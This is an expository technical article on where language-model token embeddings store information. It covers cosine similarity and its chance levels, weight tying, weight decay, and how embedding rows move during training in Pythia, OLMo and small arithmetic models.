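# Where Token Embeddings Store Information: Cosine Similarity, Small Subspaces and Embedding Geometry

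## Token embeddings and what cosine similarity measures

A token embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents one token in a language model. Tokens are the pieces into which the model's tokenizer splits text, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) puts typical vocabularies at 30,000 to 130,000 tokens and typical embeddings at 768 to 8,192 entries. A model has two embeddings for every token. It looks up the input embedding when the token occurs in the text, and it uses the output embedding, or unembedding, to score the token as a candidate for the next token. Both start as random numbers, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model's weights.

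Researchers usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. This measure is convenient but easy to misread. After training, a token's vector can be nearly perpendicular to the vector it started from, and two nearly perpendicular vectors can have the same effect on the model's output. Explaining these facts requires understanding what the vectors do and what a cosine near zero means in two thousand dimensions.

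### From one token to the next

Suppose a text ends in "Barack", and the tokenizer treats the name as a single token. The token has a number, and the model looks up the row with that number in its input table, a matrix with one row per token and *d* columns. Papers often write this lookup as an equivalent multiplication of the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's number and 0 everywhere else.

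That row becomes the starting value of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream: a running sum of *d* numbers at each position in the text. A layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, computes something from the product, and "writes" by adding its result back to the stream. Each layer does this twice. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward network works on each position separately. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, write the standard layer as

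Y = X + Attention(norm(X)), Z = Y + FFN(norm(Y)).

Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Doubling the input row for "Barack" would therefore leave the input to the first attention step unchanged at that token. It would still affect later steps, because everything the layers add to the residual stream would be half as large relative to the row.

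After the last layer and one more normalisation, the position of "Barack" holds a final state *h*. The model scores each token *k* in the vocabulary by a dot product with that token's output embedding *u*ₖ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

sₖ = uₖ · h, pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. An output row twice as long gets twice the score at the same angle, so the cosine alone does not determine which token gets the highest score.

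The input embedding stays in the sum to the end, so one path through the model bypasses the layers. Elhage and colleagues point out that this direct path can contribute only bigram statistics, which describe how likely each token is to immediately follow another. It helps predict "Obama" after "Barack" if the input embedding of "Barack" has a large dot product with the output embedding of "Obama". Its dot product with the output embedding of "Barack" need not be large, since a name is seldom repeated immediately. A token's input and output embeddings serve different purposes, so there is no reason to expect them to point in the same direction.

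### One table or two, and how they start

Training also updates a token's input and output vectors differently. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) derived the gradients for recurrent networks, the architecture that preceded transformers. Each prediction moves every row of the output table along the current final state h, because the gradient of the loss is (pₖ − 1)h for the token that actually came next and pₖh for every other token, where pₖ is the probability the model gave token k. The same prediction moves only the input rows of tokens the model has just read, and the gradient reaches them only after passing back through the whole network. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) notes that in transformers, too, an input row receives no gradient unless its token occurs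 in the current batch of text. Rare tokens therefore get few updates to their input rows and frequent small ones to their output rows.

Press and Wolf proposed using one table for both jobs, now called weight tying. On a standard news corpus, it cut the parameters of their large model from 66 to 51 million and improved its test perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) from 78.4 to 74.3. The saving matters most in small models. According to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026), the two tables make up 73.4% of all parameters in Pythia-70M, the smallest in a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and 9.2% in Pythia-2.8B. In line with this, Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie their tables, while those with 8 billion or more keep them separate. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists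 Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied.

A tied table resembles an output table more than an input table. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. After they fitted a linear map between the tables, the tied rows had a mean cosine of 0.719 with the untied output rows and 0.525 with the untied input rows. In a new tied training run, the output side supplied about 70% of the gradient over the first 1,000 steps. The two OLMo versions were trained on different editions of the same dataset, so tying is not the only difference between them. But Press and Wolf had predicted the result from the update rules ten years earlier and found it in much smaller networks. Measurements on a tied table are therefore weak evidence about a table used only for input.

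Before training starts, the software fills the tables with independent random numbers, commonly from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of around 0.02. A row of 2,048 such numbers has a length of about 0.02 × √2048, or 0.9. This starting length strongly affects the cosines that researchers later report.

### Cosine similarity and its chance level

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by both lengths:

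cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones. Random vectors in many dimensions usually have a cosine similarity close to 0, which is much less common in a plane.

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows that the cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions has a typical size of 1/√d. If we rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along axis 1, the cosine is x₁, the first coordinate of the second vector scaled to length 1. The squares of that vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d, including x₁². The typical size of the cosine is therefore 0.036 at d = 768, 0.022 at d = 2048 and 0.011 at d = 8192.

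*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the full distribution of the angle θ between two random vectors. The density is proportional to (sin θ) to the power d − 2, which for large *d* is very nearly a normal curve around 90° with a standard deviation of 1/√d radians. At d = 2048 that is about 1.3°, so two thirds of random pairs lie between 88.7° and 91.3°. The paper also gives a result for the smallest angle among many random vectors. A table of 50,000 random rows contains 1.25 billion pairs, and at d = 2048 the most similar pair should have a cosine of roughly 0.13. A nearest-neighbour search will therefore find cosines of that size even in an untrained table.

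A cosine of 0.15 between two vectors picked in advance is nearly seven standard deviations from zero, which is too large to attribute to chance even though the vectors are near-orthogonal (81°). Averaging over thousands of tokens can reveal far smaller departures from chance.

### Three things to compare

Researchers apply the cosine formula to different pairs of vectors, and much confusion comes from treating the results as the same measurement. *Cosine to start* compares a token's vector after training with its vector before training. *Pairwise cosine* compares the vectors of two different tokens in one table. *Relational structure* is the whole pattern of similarities among the tokens, regardless of each vector's absolute direction.

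Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the relational structure of two embedding tables by correlating the distances between every pair of tokens in one table with the distances between the same pairs in the other. The tables can have different numbers of dimensions because RSA compares only the distances. Neuroscientists devised RSA to compare brain recordings with other data, and Papadimitriou and Prince use it to compare embedding tables with human judgements of word similarity.

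Cosine to start cannot distinguish a harmless change to the embedding table from a destructive one. If every row undergoes the same random rotation, cosine to start drops to chance for every token, but the pairwise cosines and the relational structure stay exactly the same. Elhage and colleagues observe that a transformer would also behave the same, provided that every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream rotated with the table. If the rows are instead randomly reassigned among the tokens, cosine to start also drops to chance and the average pairwise cosine is again unchanged, but the relational structure is lost, along with everything the table held about the tokens.

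In the trained model OLMo-1B, which has untied embeddings, Lopardo and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.012, close to zero, between each token's input and output embeddings. The best rotation of one table onto the other raised the mean to 0.440, and the best linear map raised it to 0.574. Some of that increase comes from the fitting itself, because a 2048-by-2048 map can produce a cosine of about 0.2 (the square root of 2,048/50,000) even between two unrelated random tables. The rest suggests that the two tables arrange the vocabulary in partly similar ways but along quite different axes.

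Pairwise cosines rise when all rows share a common mean vector, even if the rest of each row distinguishes the tokens well. They also depend on how the model scales its dimensions. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved this for matrix factorisation, a linear method behind many recommender systems, where predictions are dot products between user vectors and item vectors. Multiplying each dimension of the user vectors by some number and dividing the same dimension of the item vectors by it leaves every prediction unchanged but can change the cosines. One choice of scaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the point to any invertible linear map, which preserves the information in a representation but can change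 its cosines.

Transformers have this freedom at the output. The last RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain just before the dot product with the output embeddings, so halving a gain and doubling the matching column of an untied output table leaves every score unchanged but changes the cosines between output embeddings. However, Steck and colleagues also show that when training penalises the size of each set of vectors separately, as ordinary weight decay does, the solution in their linear model is unique up to rotation, so the cosines are well defined, though they partly reflect the penalty.

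### How far a vector has moved

Cosine to start has a simple relation to distance. Call the starting vector e₀ and the displacement over training Δ, and suppose that Δ is orthogonal to e₀ and *r* times as long. The supposition is reasonable as a first guess, because the training text has nothing to do with the random start, and unrelated directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The trained vector is e₁ = e₀ + Δ. Its dot product with e₀ is just |e₀|², since Δ contributes nothing, and by Pythagoras its length is |e₀|√(1 + r²). Dividing gives

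cos(e₀, e₁) = 1 / √(1 + r²).

If the displacement is as long as the starting vector (*r* = 1), the cosine similarity is 0.71. For the similarity to fall to 0.15, the displacement has to be about 6.6 times as long as the starting vector. The table below applies the formula to averages that Lopardo and colleagues measured in models with untied embedding tables.

| Table | Training step | Mean cosine to start | *r* from the formula |
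|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, input | 20,000 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| OLMo-1B, output | 20,000 | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| OLMo-7B, input | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| OLMo-7B, output | 50,000 | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| Pythia-1B, input | end of training | 0.32 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-1B, output | end of training | 0.21 | 4.7 |

The output tables move further in each model, as one would expect from gradients that reach every row at every step.

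A low cosine between a row's initial and trained values thus means that the row has moved far *relative to its starting length*. A displacement of length 1 gives a cosine of 0.67 for a row that started at length 0.9. If the row instead started at length 0.09, because the initialization used a standard deviation of 0.002 rather than 0.02, the same displacement gives a cosine of 0.09, even though training may have added the same information in both cases.

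A low cosine also does not show that training has erased the starting vector. In the orthogonal case, e₀ is still fully present, and training has added a larger vector to it. But many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and so reduces the starting component. The share of e₀ that survives equals the cosine multiplied by the ratio of the trained length to the starting length, so it cannot be determined from the cosine alone. With a cosine of 0.15, a row that has grown to 6.7 times its starting length retains all of e₀. A row that has kept its original length retains 15% of it, and needed a total displacement of only 1.3 times that length to get there.

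### The directions that count

None of this yet says whether a displacement matters to the model. For a small change Δ to an embedding, the change in the loss is approximately

L(e + Δ) − L(e) ≈ g · Δ,

where *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. Whatever part of Δ is orthogonal to *g* has no effect to first order, even if it makes up nearly all of Δ's length. The gradient differs from one context to the next, so a single *g* is not enough. Averaging the square of g · Δ over many contexts gives ΔᵀGΔ, where G is the average of the matrices ggᵀ. The eigenvectors of G with large eigenvalues are the directions in which a change usually makes a difference, and together they span the relevant subspace. Output embeddings have a simpler version. Changing uₖ by Δ changes the token's score by exactly Δ · h, so the relevant directions are those that the model's final states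 occupy.

If two random vectors of 1,024 entries agree on 16 coordinates and are independent on the other 1,008, their expected cosine is about 0.016. *Mathematics of Data Science* gives the rule that *k* coordinates of a random *d*-dimensional vector hold about *k/d* of its squared length. The 16 shared coordinates therefore contribute about 16/1024 to the cosine, and the rest contribute zero on average. Cosines between independent random vectors of this dimension have a standard deviation of about 0.031, so we can't detect the agreement from the cosine of any one pair.

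Suppose that the next layer uses only those 16 coordinates. Its matrix has zeros in the other 1,008 columns, so it computes the same result from both vectors. (Normalisation makes the results differ slightly, because it divides each vector by a length that depends on all its coordinates, but random vectors of this size differ in length by only a few percent.) Conversely, if two vectors agree on the 1,008 coordinates and differ only in sign on the 16, their cosine is about 0.97, but the layer receives opposite inputs. The same is true if the 16 coordinates are replaced by any 16 orthogonal directions. If each direction mixes all 1,024 entries, inspecting single entries won't reveal them.

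Mukhopadhyay and colleagues looked for coordinates that layers ignore in three Llama models and one Qwen3 model, with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters. They concentrated on the five to ten coordinates per model that reach abnormally large values. Attention reads the stream through the query, key and value matrices. The query and value matrices, and the matrices through which the feed-forward network reads, give these coordinates less weight than nearly all others, while the key matrix weakens them only modestly. In the most extreme result, at the layer that most neglects the typical coordinate of this kind, that coordinate still receives about 28% of the average squared weight. A direction that mixes many coordinates can receive less weight than any single one, so this does not rule out directions that go almost entirely unread.

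Experiments that perturb the residual stream and measure the effect test the importance of directions more directly. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) added random perturbations to activations inside GPT-2. The length of a perturbation predicted the change in loss poorly, and the first-order estimate |g · Δ| was generally better, especially for small perturbations and in later layers. The effect varied with direction by up to three orders of magnitude. That figure probably overstates how much direction matters, because in any single context some random directions will happen to be nearly orthogonal to *g* and have almost no effect. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) took medians over 30 prompts, which removes most of these chance cases, and still found up to a 70-fold difference between the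 least and most responsive directions tested.

They also found that small perturbations of any kind tend to have little effect, and that the response rises steeply only beyond a certain angle. This limits how much the gradient can reveal about embeddings, because it describes the model's behaviour only near one point, and a row that has moved several times its own length is no longer near that point. To measure the effect of such a large change, one has to run the model with the old vector and with the new one.

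Relevance is a matter of degree, so the relevant subspace has no natural boundary. The number of dimensions that count as relevant depends on how large an effect a researcher is willing to ignore, and two researchers with different cut-offs can report very different numbers for the same embedding table.

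## Pythia and OLMo: which tokens keep a trace of their random start

Training overwrites the random starting values in an embedding table more for some tokens than for others. Papadimitriou and Prince tracked this across 153 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. Both models have separate input and output embedding tables, so each table receives only the gradients from its own role. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a schedule of checkpoints that begins with the untrained model and later saves one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step uses about 2.1 million tokens of text.

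### How RSA compares two tables

Papadimitriou and Prince used Spearman distance for the distances that RSA correlates. It depends only on the rank order of each vector's entries. Take the vectors (0.3, −0.1, 0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3). Replacing each entry by its rank within its vector gives (3, 1, 4, 2) and (2, 1, 4, 3). The correlation between these ranks is 0.8, so the distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Ranking keeps a few oversized coordinates from dominating the result. The choice made little difference in the comparisons of word meaning, where cosine and Euclidean distance gave nearly identical results.

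A set of 100 words has 4,950 such distances. Kendall's τ measures how far two tables agree on their order. Pick two word pairs, say cat–dog and cat–road, and check whether both tables put the same pair closer together. If C such comparisons agree and D disagree, then, leaving ties aside,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

A τ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. At τ = 0.1, the tables agree on 55% of the comparisons and disagree on 45%.

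One of the two sets of distances can also come from outside the model. For grammar, Papadimitriou and Prince set the distance between two words to 0 if they share a part of speech and 1 otherwise. For meaning, they used people's ratings of word pairs and computed the correlation over only those pairs. They also compared each checkpoint with the last one of the same run, which shows how soon the final arrangement appears.

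### Linguistic structure forms early

In Pythia, the input table's correlation with SimLex-999, a set of similarity ratings for 999 word pairs, came close to its final value within 10,000 steps, or 7% of the run. Three syntactic measures, which group words by part of speech, Wiktionary usage tags, and VerbNet class (verbs that take the same kinds of arguments), peaked at around 15% of training and then settled at a lower level. The output table gave similar results, and so did OLMo, except that OLMo's correlation with part of speech kept rising after its slope changed early in training.

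The correlation may decline after its peak, even if the table has lost no grammatical information, because the table goes on to encode finer distinctions than a matrix of zeros and ones can capture. A measure that combined part of speech with Wiktionary tags supports this reading. It matched the Pythia table best of all the syntactic measures, and its correlation rose more steadily and levelled off later.

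The final table reflects similarity much more than association. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.56 for similar pairs, such as "car" and "truck", but 0.21 for related ones, such as "car" and "road". For GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50. This difference may arise because a transformer can compute associations between words in its later layers, which GloVe does not have, but Papadimitriou and Prince did not test this.

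### What remains of the random start

To study frequency, Papadimitriou and Prince split the 1,000 most frequent words into ten buckets of 100 and ran the comparison with the final checkpoint within each bucket. The table is random noise at step 0, so any correlation between it and the final table must be a trace of that noise. Only the 100 most frequent words had a correlation of zero. Less frequent words kept some of the random arrangement to the end of training, and OLMo showed the same pattern. When they grouped words by part of speech instead, τ was above 0.1 for lexical words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and lower, but still nonzero, for function words such as pronouns and prepositions.

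A τ of 0.1 is small but well outside the roughly 0.01 expected by chance for 4,950 independent distances. It is a correlation between relational structures; this part of the study did not measure the cosine similarity between embeddings and their starting values.

A rough calculation relates each row's cosine with its own start to the correlation between old and new pairwise cosines. Suppose that every trained row has cosine *c* with its own start and that the rest of the row is unrelated to any starting vector. The cosine between two trained rows is then c² times the cosine between their starts, plus unrelated terms. If the trained cosines vary at least as much as random ones, the correlation between old and new cosines can be at most c². For roughly normal data, a τ of 0.1 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.16, so *c* would have to be about 0.4 or more. Even a τ this small can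 therefore occur when rows have a large cosine with their starts.

The same calculation weakens the claim that the most frequent words keep no trace of their random start. A cosine of 0.15 between the words' trained and starting vectors would produce a relational correlation of at most 0.02, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 100 words. Yet in Pythia 12B, whose vectors have 5,120 entries, a cosine of 0.15 is about ten times the chance level.

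### Frequent words get better gradients, not just more of them

An input row gets a gradient only when its token occurs. Papadimitriou and Prince suggest that frequent words therefore get enough updates to reshape their rows completely, while rarer words do not. This explanation is convincing for tokens that are absent from most batches.

It explains less of the differences within the top 1,000. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the 1,000th word in a vocabulary of 50,000 still occurs about 180 times in a batch of 2.1 million tokens. Nearly all 1,000 rows therefore get a gradient at every step.

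Each gradient averages over more occurrences for a frequent word than for a rare one. By the same estimate, the most frequent word occurs about 180,000 times per batch. Averaging over more occurrences removes more noise, so successive updates to a frequent word's row should point in more similar directions and move the row further.

This would also explain a finding that otherwise looks paradoxical. Frequent words reach their final arrangement in fewer steps, but they change less per occurrence. Adam, the optimizer used for both models, rescales gradients so that the length of a step depends little on their size. If 180 occurrences and 180,000 occurrences both produce one step of similar length, the movement per occurrence has to be far smaller for the frequent word. (The content of these gradients, and what they write into a row, is a separate matter.)

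### Weight decay shrinks the start

Weight decay acts on a row whether or not its token occurs. In AdamW, the usual version of Adam for language models, each step changes a weight *w* to

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηₜλ) wₜ − ηₜuₜ,

where ηₜ is the learning rate, λ is the decay setting and uₜ is the rescaled gradient. After T steps the starting value w₀ has been through every one of these multiplications, so its contribution to the final weight is

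w₀ × Πₜ(1 − ηₜλ) ≈ w₀ × exp(−λ Σₜηₜ).

Weight decay multiplies every entry of the row by the same factor, so decay alone changes the row's length but not its direction or its cosine similarity to its random start.

Tokens that never occur in training show this most clearly. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found 251 input rows of almost zero length in OLMoE-1B-7B, another open model from the Allen Institute. None of these rows' tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training text. All but one of the rows had lengths between 3.2 and 3.5 × 10⁻¹², in line with what the decay schedule predicts for a row that never gets a gradient. Such a row is its random start divided by about 260 billion, so its cosine to that start is still 1.

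If the token eventually occurs, Adam moves each entry by roughly the learning rate. Even at a rate of 10⁻⁵, that displacement is tens of millions of times as long as the row, so the row's cosine similarity to its starting value falls to chance in one step. Tied tables avoid the problem because output gradients reach every row. Among tokens that can occur in real text, Liu and colleagues found near-zero rows in 67 of 190 untied models and in none of 101 tied ones.

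Weight decay shrinks old updates along with the random initial value. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) therefore describes a trained weight as a moving average of past updates, in which recent updates count most. The average covers roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient.

### A worked example

EleutherAI's published configuration file for Pythia 12B sets λ to 0.1. The learning rate climbs to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 1% of the 143,000 steps, then falls along a cosine curve to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. It averages 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the rates add up to about 9.4 over the run. Multiplying by λ gives 0.94, and exp(−0.94) is 0.39. If the software applied decay in the form above, 39% of each starting vector was left at the end. A row with the same length at the end as at the start would have a cosine to start of 0.39, provided the updates were orthogonal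 to the start. This is close to the 0.4 estimated from the lexical words.

OLMo 7B's schedule applied more total weight decay. In *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) report the same λ, a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a linear decline to a tenth of that. Ai2 (the Allen Institute) lists a checkpoint at step 556,000, after 2.46 trillion tokens. By then the decay exponent is about 9.2, which leaves 0.01% of a row's starting vector. If the updates to a row add up to only a tenth of its starting length, its cosine to its start would be 0.995 without decay and 0.001 with this much decay.

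| Model | Peak learning rate | Steps | λ Σ η | Fraction of the start left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 143,000 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| OLMo 7B | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 556,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.22 million | about 26 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |

Papadimitriou and Prince found that less frequent words in OLMo also kept a relational trace of their start, but OLMo's leftover of 0.01% is far too small to produce one. Under decay, a component of a row lasts only if gradients keep adding to it. Perhaps the layers adapt to the random vectors early in training, so that moving a row fully away from its start would raise the loss. In that case, training maintains the trace in OLMo. This is conjecture, and it assumes that the first OLMo checkpoint in the comparison was the untrained model. A checkpoint from step 1,000 would already contain learned structure.

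The first OLMo models applied weight decay to their embeddings, but OLMo 2 dropped it to make training more stable (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*). *Olmo 3* (2025) also leaves it out. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, measured how this choice affects row size in smaller networks they trained. With decay, the entries of frequent tokens' rows settled at a typical size of about √(η/2λ). Without it, they were about three times as large after 22,000 steps and still growing.

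In the public 1B version of OLMo 2, the typical entry of the input table grew from 0.020 at the start to 0.153 at step 300,000. If the growth was orthogonal to the starting vectors, the cosine to start had fallen to about 0.13, even though decay had not shrunk those vectors. OLMo 7B can reach a low cosine because its starting vectors have almost vanished, while OLMo 2 can do so because training has added larger vectors to starting vectors that remain intact.

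### Rows keep moving after the linguistic measures settle

Most of the linguistic correlations in Pythia change little after step 20,000, but the embedding rows keep moving substantially through the rest of the run. Papadimitriou and Prince found this by measuring how far 1,000 randomly chosen rows were from their final positions.

Some of this movement brings related words together. The word pairs in the vocabulary whose distance shrank most between steps 20,000 and 142,000 were mostly technical nouns and their plurals, such as "neutrino" and "neutrinos" or "qubit" and "qubits". The largest decrease in Spearman distance was 0.476, and the largest increase was 0.176. The pairs that moved apart were mostly a common word and a fragment, such as "of" and "teasp". Papadimitriou and Prince suggest that a rare noun moves closer to its plural as the model learns what the noun means, since the two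 forms mean nearly the same thing. These pairs are the extremes among more than a billion, so they are not a representative sample, but it would be odd for chance to select so many singulars and plurals.

The table also became more organized by frequency. Throughout training, the distance between two words correlated more and more strongly with the difference in their frequency ranks. The correlation with the difference in their raw counts did not rise steadily. A few very common words dominate the differences in raw counts, so the two measures order word pairs quite differently.

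The correlation between the relational structures of the input and output tables was low throughout training. It peaked at about 15% of training and then declined, and it was higher for frequent words. Both tables correlate with the same linguistic measures, so the structure they share seems to form early, and later training adds structure specific to processing input tokens or to predicting output tokens.

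Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, found a related effect of frequency in smaller Pythia models and in SmolLM2. They averaged each token's row over the later checkpoints and measured how far the row strayed from that average. This distance correlated at about −0.5 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so the rows of frequent tokens tended to stray less. However, they measured absolute distance and cite earlier work showing that frequent tokens have shorter vectors, so part of the effect may be that shorter vectors move less. In EuroBERT, which learns to fill in masked words from a more balanced mix of languages, the correlation was −0.2 in one model and +0.1 in another.

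### Frequency or grammar?

The most frequent English words are mostly function words such as "the" and "of". Function words also reached their final arrangement sooner than lexical words, and Papadimitriou and Prince say they cannot tell whether frequency or grammatical function is responsible.

The update rule gives some reason to favour frequency, because it depends on how often a token occurs and not directly on grammar. But grammar could still affect the gradients. A preposition occurs in many more kinds of context than a technical noun, which could make its gradients more or less consistent at the same frequency. The frequency counts are also approximate, because they come from C4, a web corpus that was neither study model's main reference for token counts, and they count whole words instead of tokens.

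Comparing function words with lexical words of equal frequency would help separate the two explanations. Uncommon prepositions such as "amid" could be compared with equally uncommon nouns, and "time" or "people" with pronouns of similar frequency. Papadimitriou and Prince similarly propose tracking each word separately and then statistically removing the effect of frequency. Training a model on text with altered word frequencies would be a stronger test, since it would change how often a word occurs without changing its grammatical role.

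## How training writes word statistics into embedding rows

"Obama" often comes right after "Barack", so training pushes the input embedding of "Barack" towards the output embedding of "Obama". Every row receives such pushes, which depend on the statistics of the training text. In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) derived which statistics enter the rows, and in what order, when the embeddings start from small random values. They tested the derivation on small networks that learn arithmetic and on one language model.

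### Probability signatures

Yao, Hang and Xu describe each token by its *probability signatures*, which record what occurs with it in the training data. The order-zero signature of a token *a* is the distribution of the next token:

P(k | a) = the probability that the next token is *k*, given *a*.

The order-one signature adds a token from the context:

P(k, j | a) = the probability that the next token is *k* and a randomly chosen context token is *j*, given *a*.

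Each higher order adds another context token. For "bank", the order-zero signature includes the probability that "account" comes next, and the order-one signature splits that probability among context tokens such as "river" and "money". Summing the order-one values over all context tokens recovers the order-zero signature, so higher orders contain all the information in lower ones.

Signatures are far too large for a row to store in full. The language model in this study has a vocabulary of 60,416 tokens, so each order-one signature has 3.65 billion entries, while each embedding row has 1,024.

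### What moves a row

The derivation uses gradient flow, an idealised form of training that follows the gradient continuously instead of in steps. The simplest case is the direct path that bypasses the layers. If we ignore the final normalisation, the score of token *k* after token *a* on this path is uₖ · wₐ, where wₐ is the input row of *a*. The row then changes at the rate

dwₐ/dt = rₐ Σₖ [P(k | a) − q(k | a)] uₖ.

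Here rₐ is the frequency of *a*, and q(k | a) is the average probability that the model gives *k* when *a* is the current token. The row moves towards the output embeddings of tokens that the model gives too little probability after *a*, and away from those it gives too much. At the start of training, the model gives every token about the same probability, so the row moves in the direction of the average output embedding of the tokens that follow *a*, minus the mean of the whole output table.

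This makes the cosines between rows follow the cosines between signatures. Suppose that X and Y each follow token *a* half the time, while X and Z each follow token *b* half the time. The two signatures have a cosine of 0.5. Random output embeddings are nearly orthogonal and about equally long, so the two displacements, one along u_X + u_Y and the other along u_X + u_Z, also have a cosine of about 0.5. (Adam distorts this somewhat. Its first step keeps little more than the sign of each entry, which turns a cosine of 0.5 into about 0.33 but leaves the ranking of pairs intact.)

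The absolute direction in which training moves a row is arbitrary. A second training run starts with different output embeddings, so the same word statistics push the row for "Barack" in an unrelated direction. The two trained rows can be nearly orthogonal even though the relationships between rows are much the same in both tables. The displacement is also nearly orthogonal to the row's own starting vector, because it is a sum of output embeddings drawn independently of that vector.

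Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, had derived a similar rule and a counterpart for output embeddings. Under the counterpart, early training moves a token's output embedding towards the input embeddings of the tokens that precede it. In a tied table, both rules apply to the same row. Yao and Xu trained small models with the Qwen2.5 architecture on five kinds of text. In the mathematical text, the tokens "/a", "/b", "/c" and "/d" often served as denominators, usually followed by "\*" or ")", and their input rows became very similar. The token "/e" never occurred in that text, and its row did not become similar to theirs.

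Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, reached a compatible result for a transformer with no embedding table, which receives each token as a one-hot vector. After *s* steps at learning rate η, the entry of its output matrix for tokens *a* and *k* is approximately

sη × P(a) [P(k | a) − 1/V],

where V is the vocabulary size. This is the early update from the equation above before the output embeddings compress it into *d* numbers. Statistics about the wider context enter the attention matrices only at the second and fourth powers of sη, which are much smaller early in training. The guarantee is short-lived: for sequences of 2,048 tokens, its conditions allow at most 28 steps. However, Im and colleagues found that the weights of a trained model continued to match the formulas well after that.

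### Why context arrives later

The direct path cannot use context, so higher-order signatures have to enter through a nonlinear part of the network. The first network that Yao and colleagues analyse adds up the embeddings of all tokens in a sequence, applies a function σ to each entry of the sum, and scores the possible answers with output embeddings. Take a sequence of two tokens, *a* and *j*, and let σ(z) = c₁z + c₂z². The correct answers then contribute

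2rₐ [ c₁ Σₖ P(k | a) uₖ + 2c₂ Σₖ P(k | a) uₖ ⊙ wₐ + 2c₂ Σₖ,ⱼ P(k, j | a) uₖ ⊙ wⱼ ]

to the rate of change of wₐ, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

The first term contains the order-zero signature and one embedding, while the last contains the order-one signature and two embeddings, because the context token adds its own row wⱼ. If a typical entry is 0.02, each additional context token multiplies the term by about 0.02. In general, when the starting entries have a standard deviation of d^(−γ), the order-*m* contribution relative to order zero is at most on the scale of d^(−mγ).

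As the embeddings grow in norm during training, the extra factors stop being small. If σ is a polynomial of degree K, each order includes terms with up to K − 1 input embeddings, and these terms dominate once the entries are large. All orders then have the same scale, and the highest order has the largest coefficient if K is much larger than the sequence length.

The derivation predicts that a polynomial of too low a degree blocks higher-order signatures. Yao and colleagues tested this with σ(z) = zᴷ on sums of two, three or four numbers that wrap around at 50. In these tasks, only the signature that includes every other number in the sum distinguishes the numbers. The network learned the task when K was at least the number of terms in the sum. When K was smaller, it never learned the task, and all the number embeddings collapsed onto one direction.

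Attention also weights each contribution. In sequences of eight tokens where one token determined the answer, attention to the other seven soon fell to almost zero, and their rows nearly stopped moving. How far a row moves therefore depends on both how often its token occurs and how much the model attends to it.

### Adding numbers from 1 to 40

In the main arithmetic task, the network reads two numbers from 1 to 40 and predicts their sum. Given one number *a*, the sum is equally likely to be any value from a + 1 to a + 40. Two numbers *a* and *b* share 40 − |a − b| of these possible sums, so the cosine between their order-zero signatures is

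1 − |a − b| / 40.

This gives a similarity of 0.975 for neighbouring numbers and 0.025 for 1 and 40. After 100 passes through the data, the embeddings formed an ordered line, and their similarities closely matched these values.

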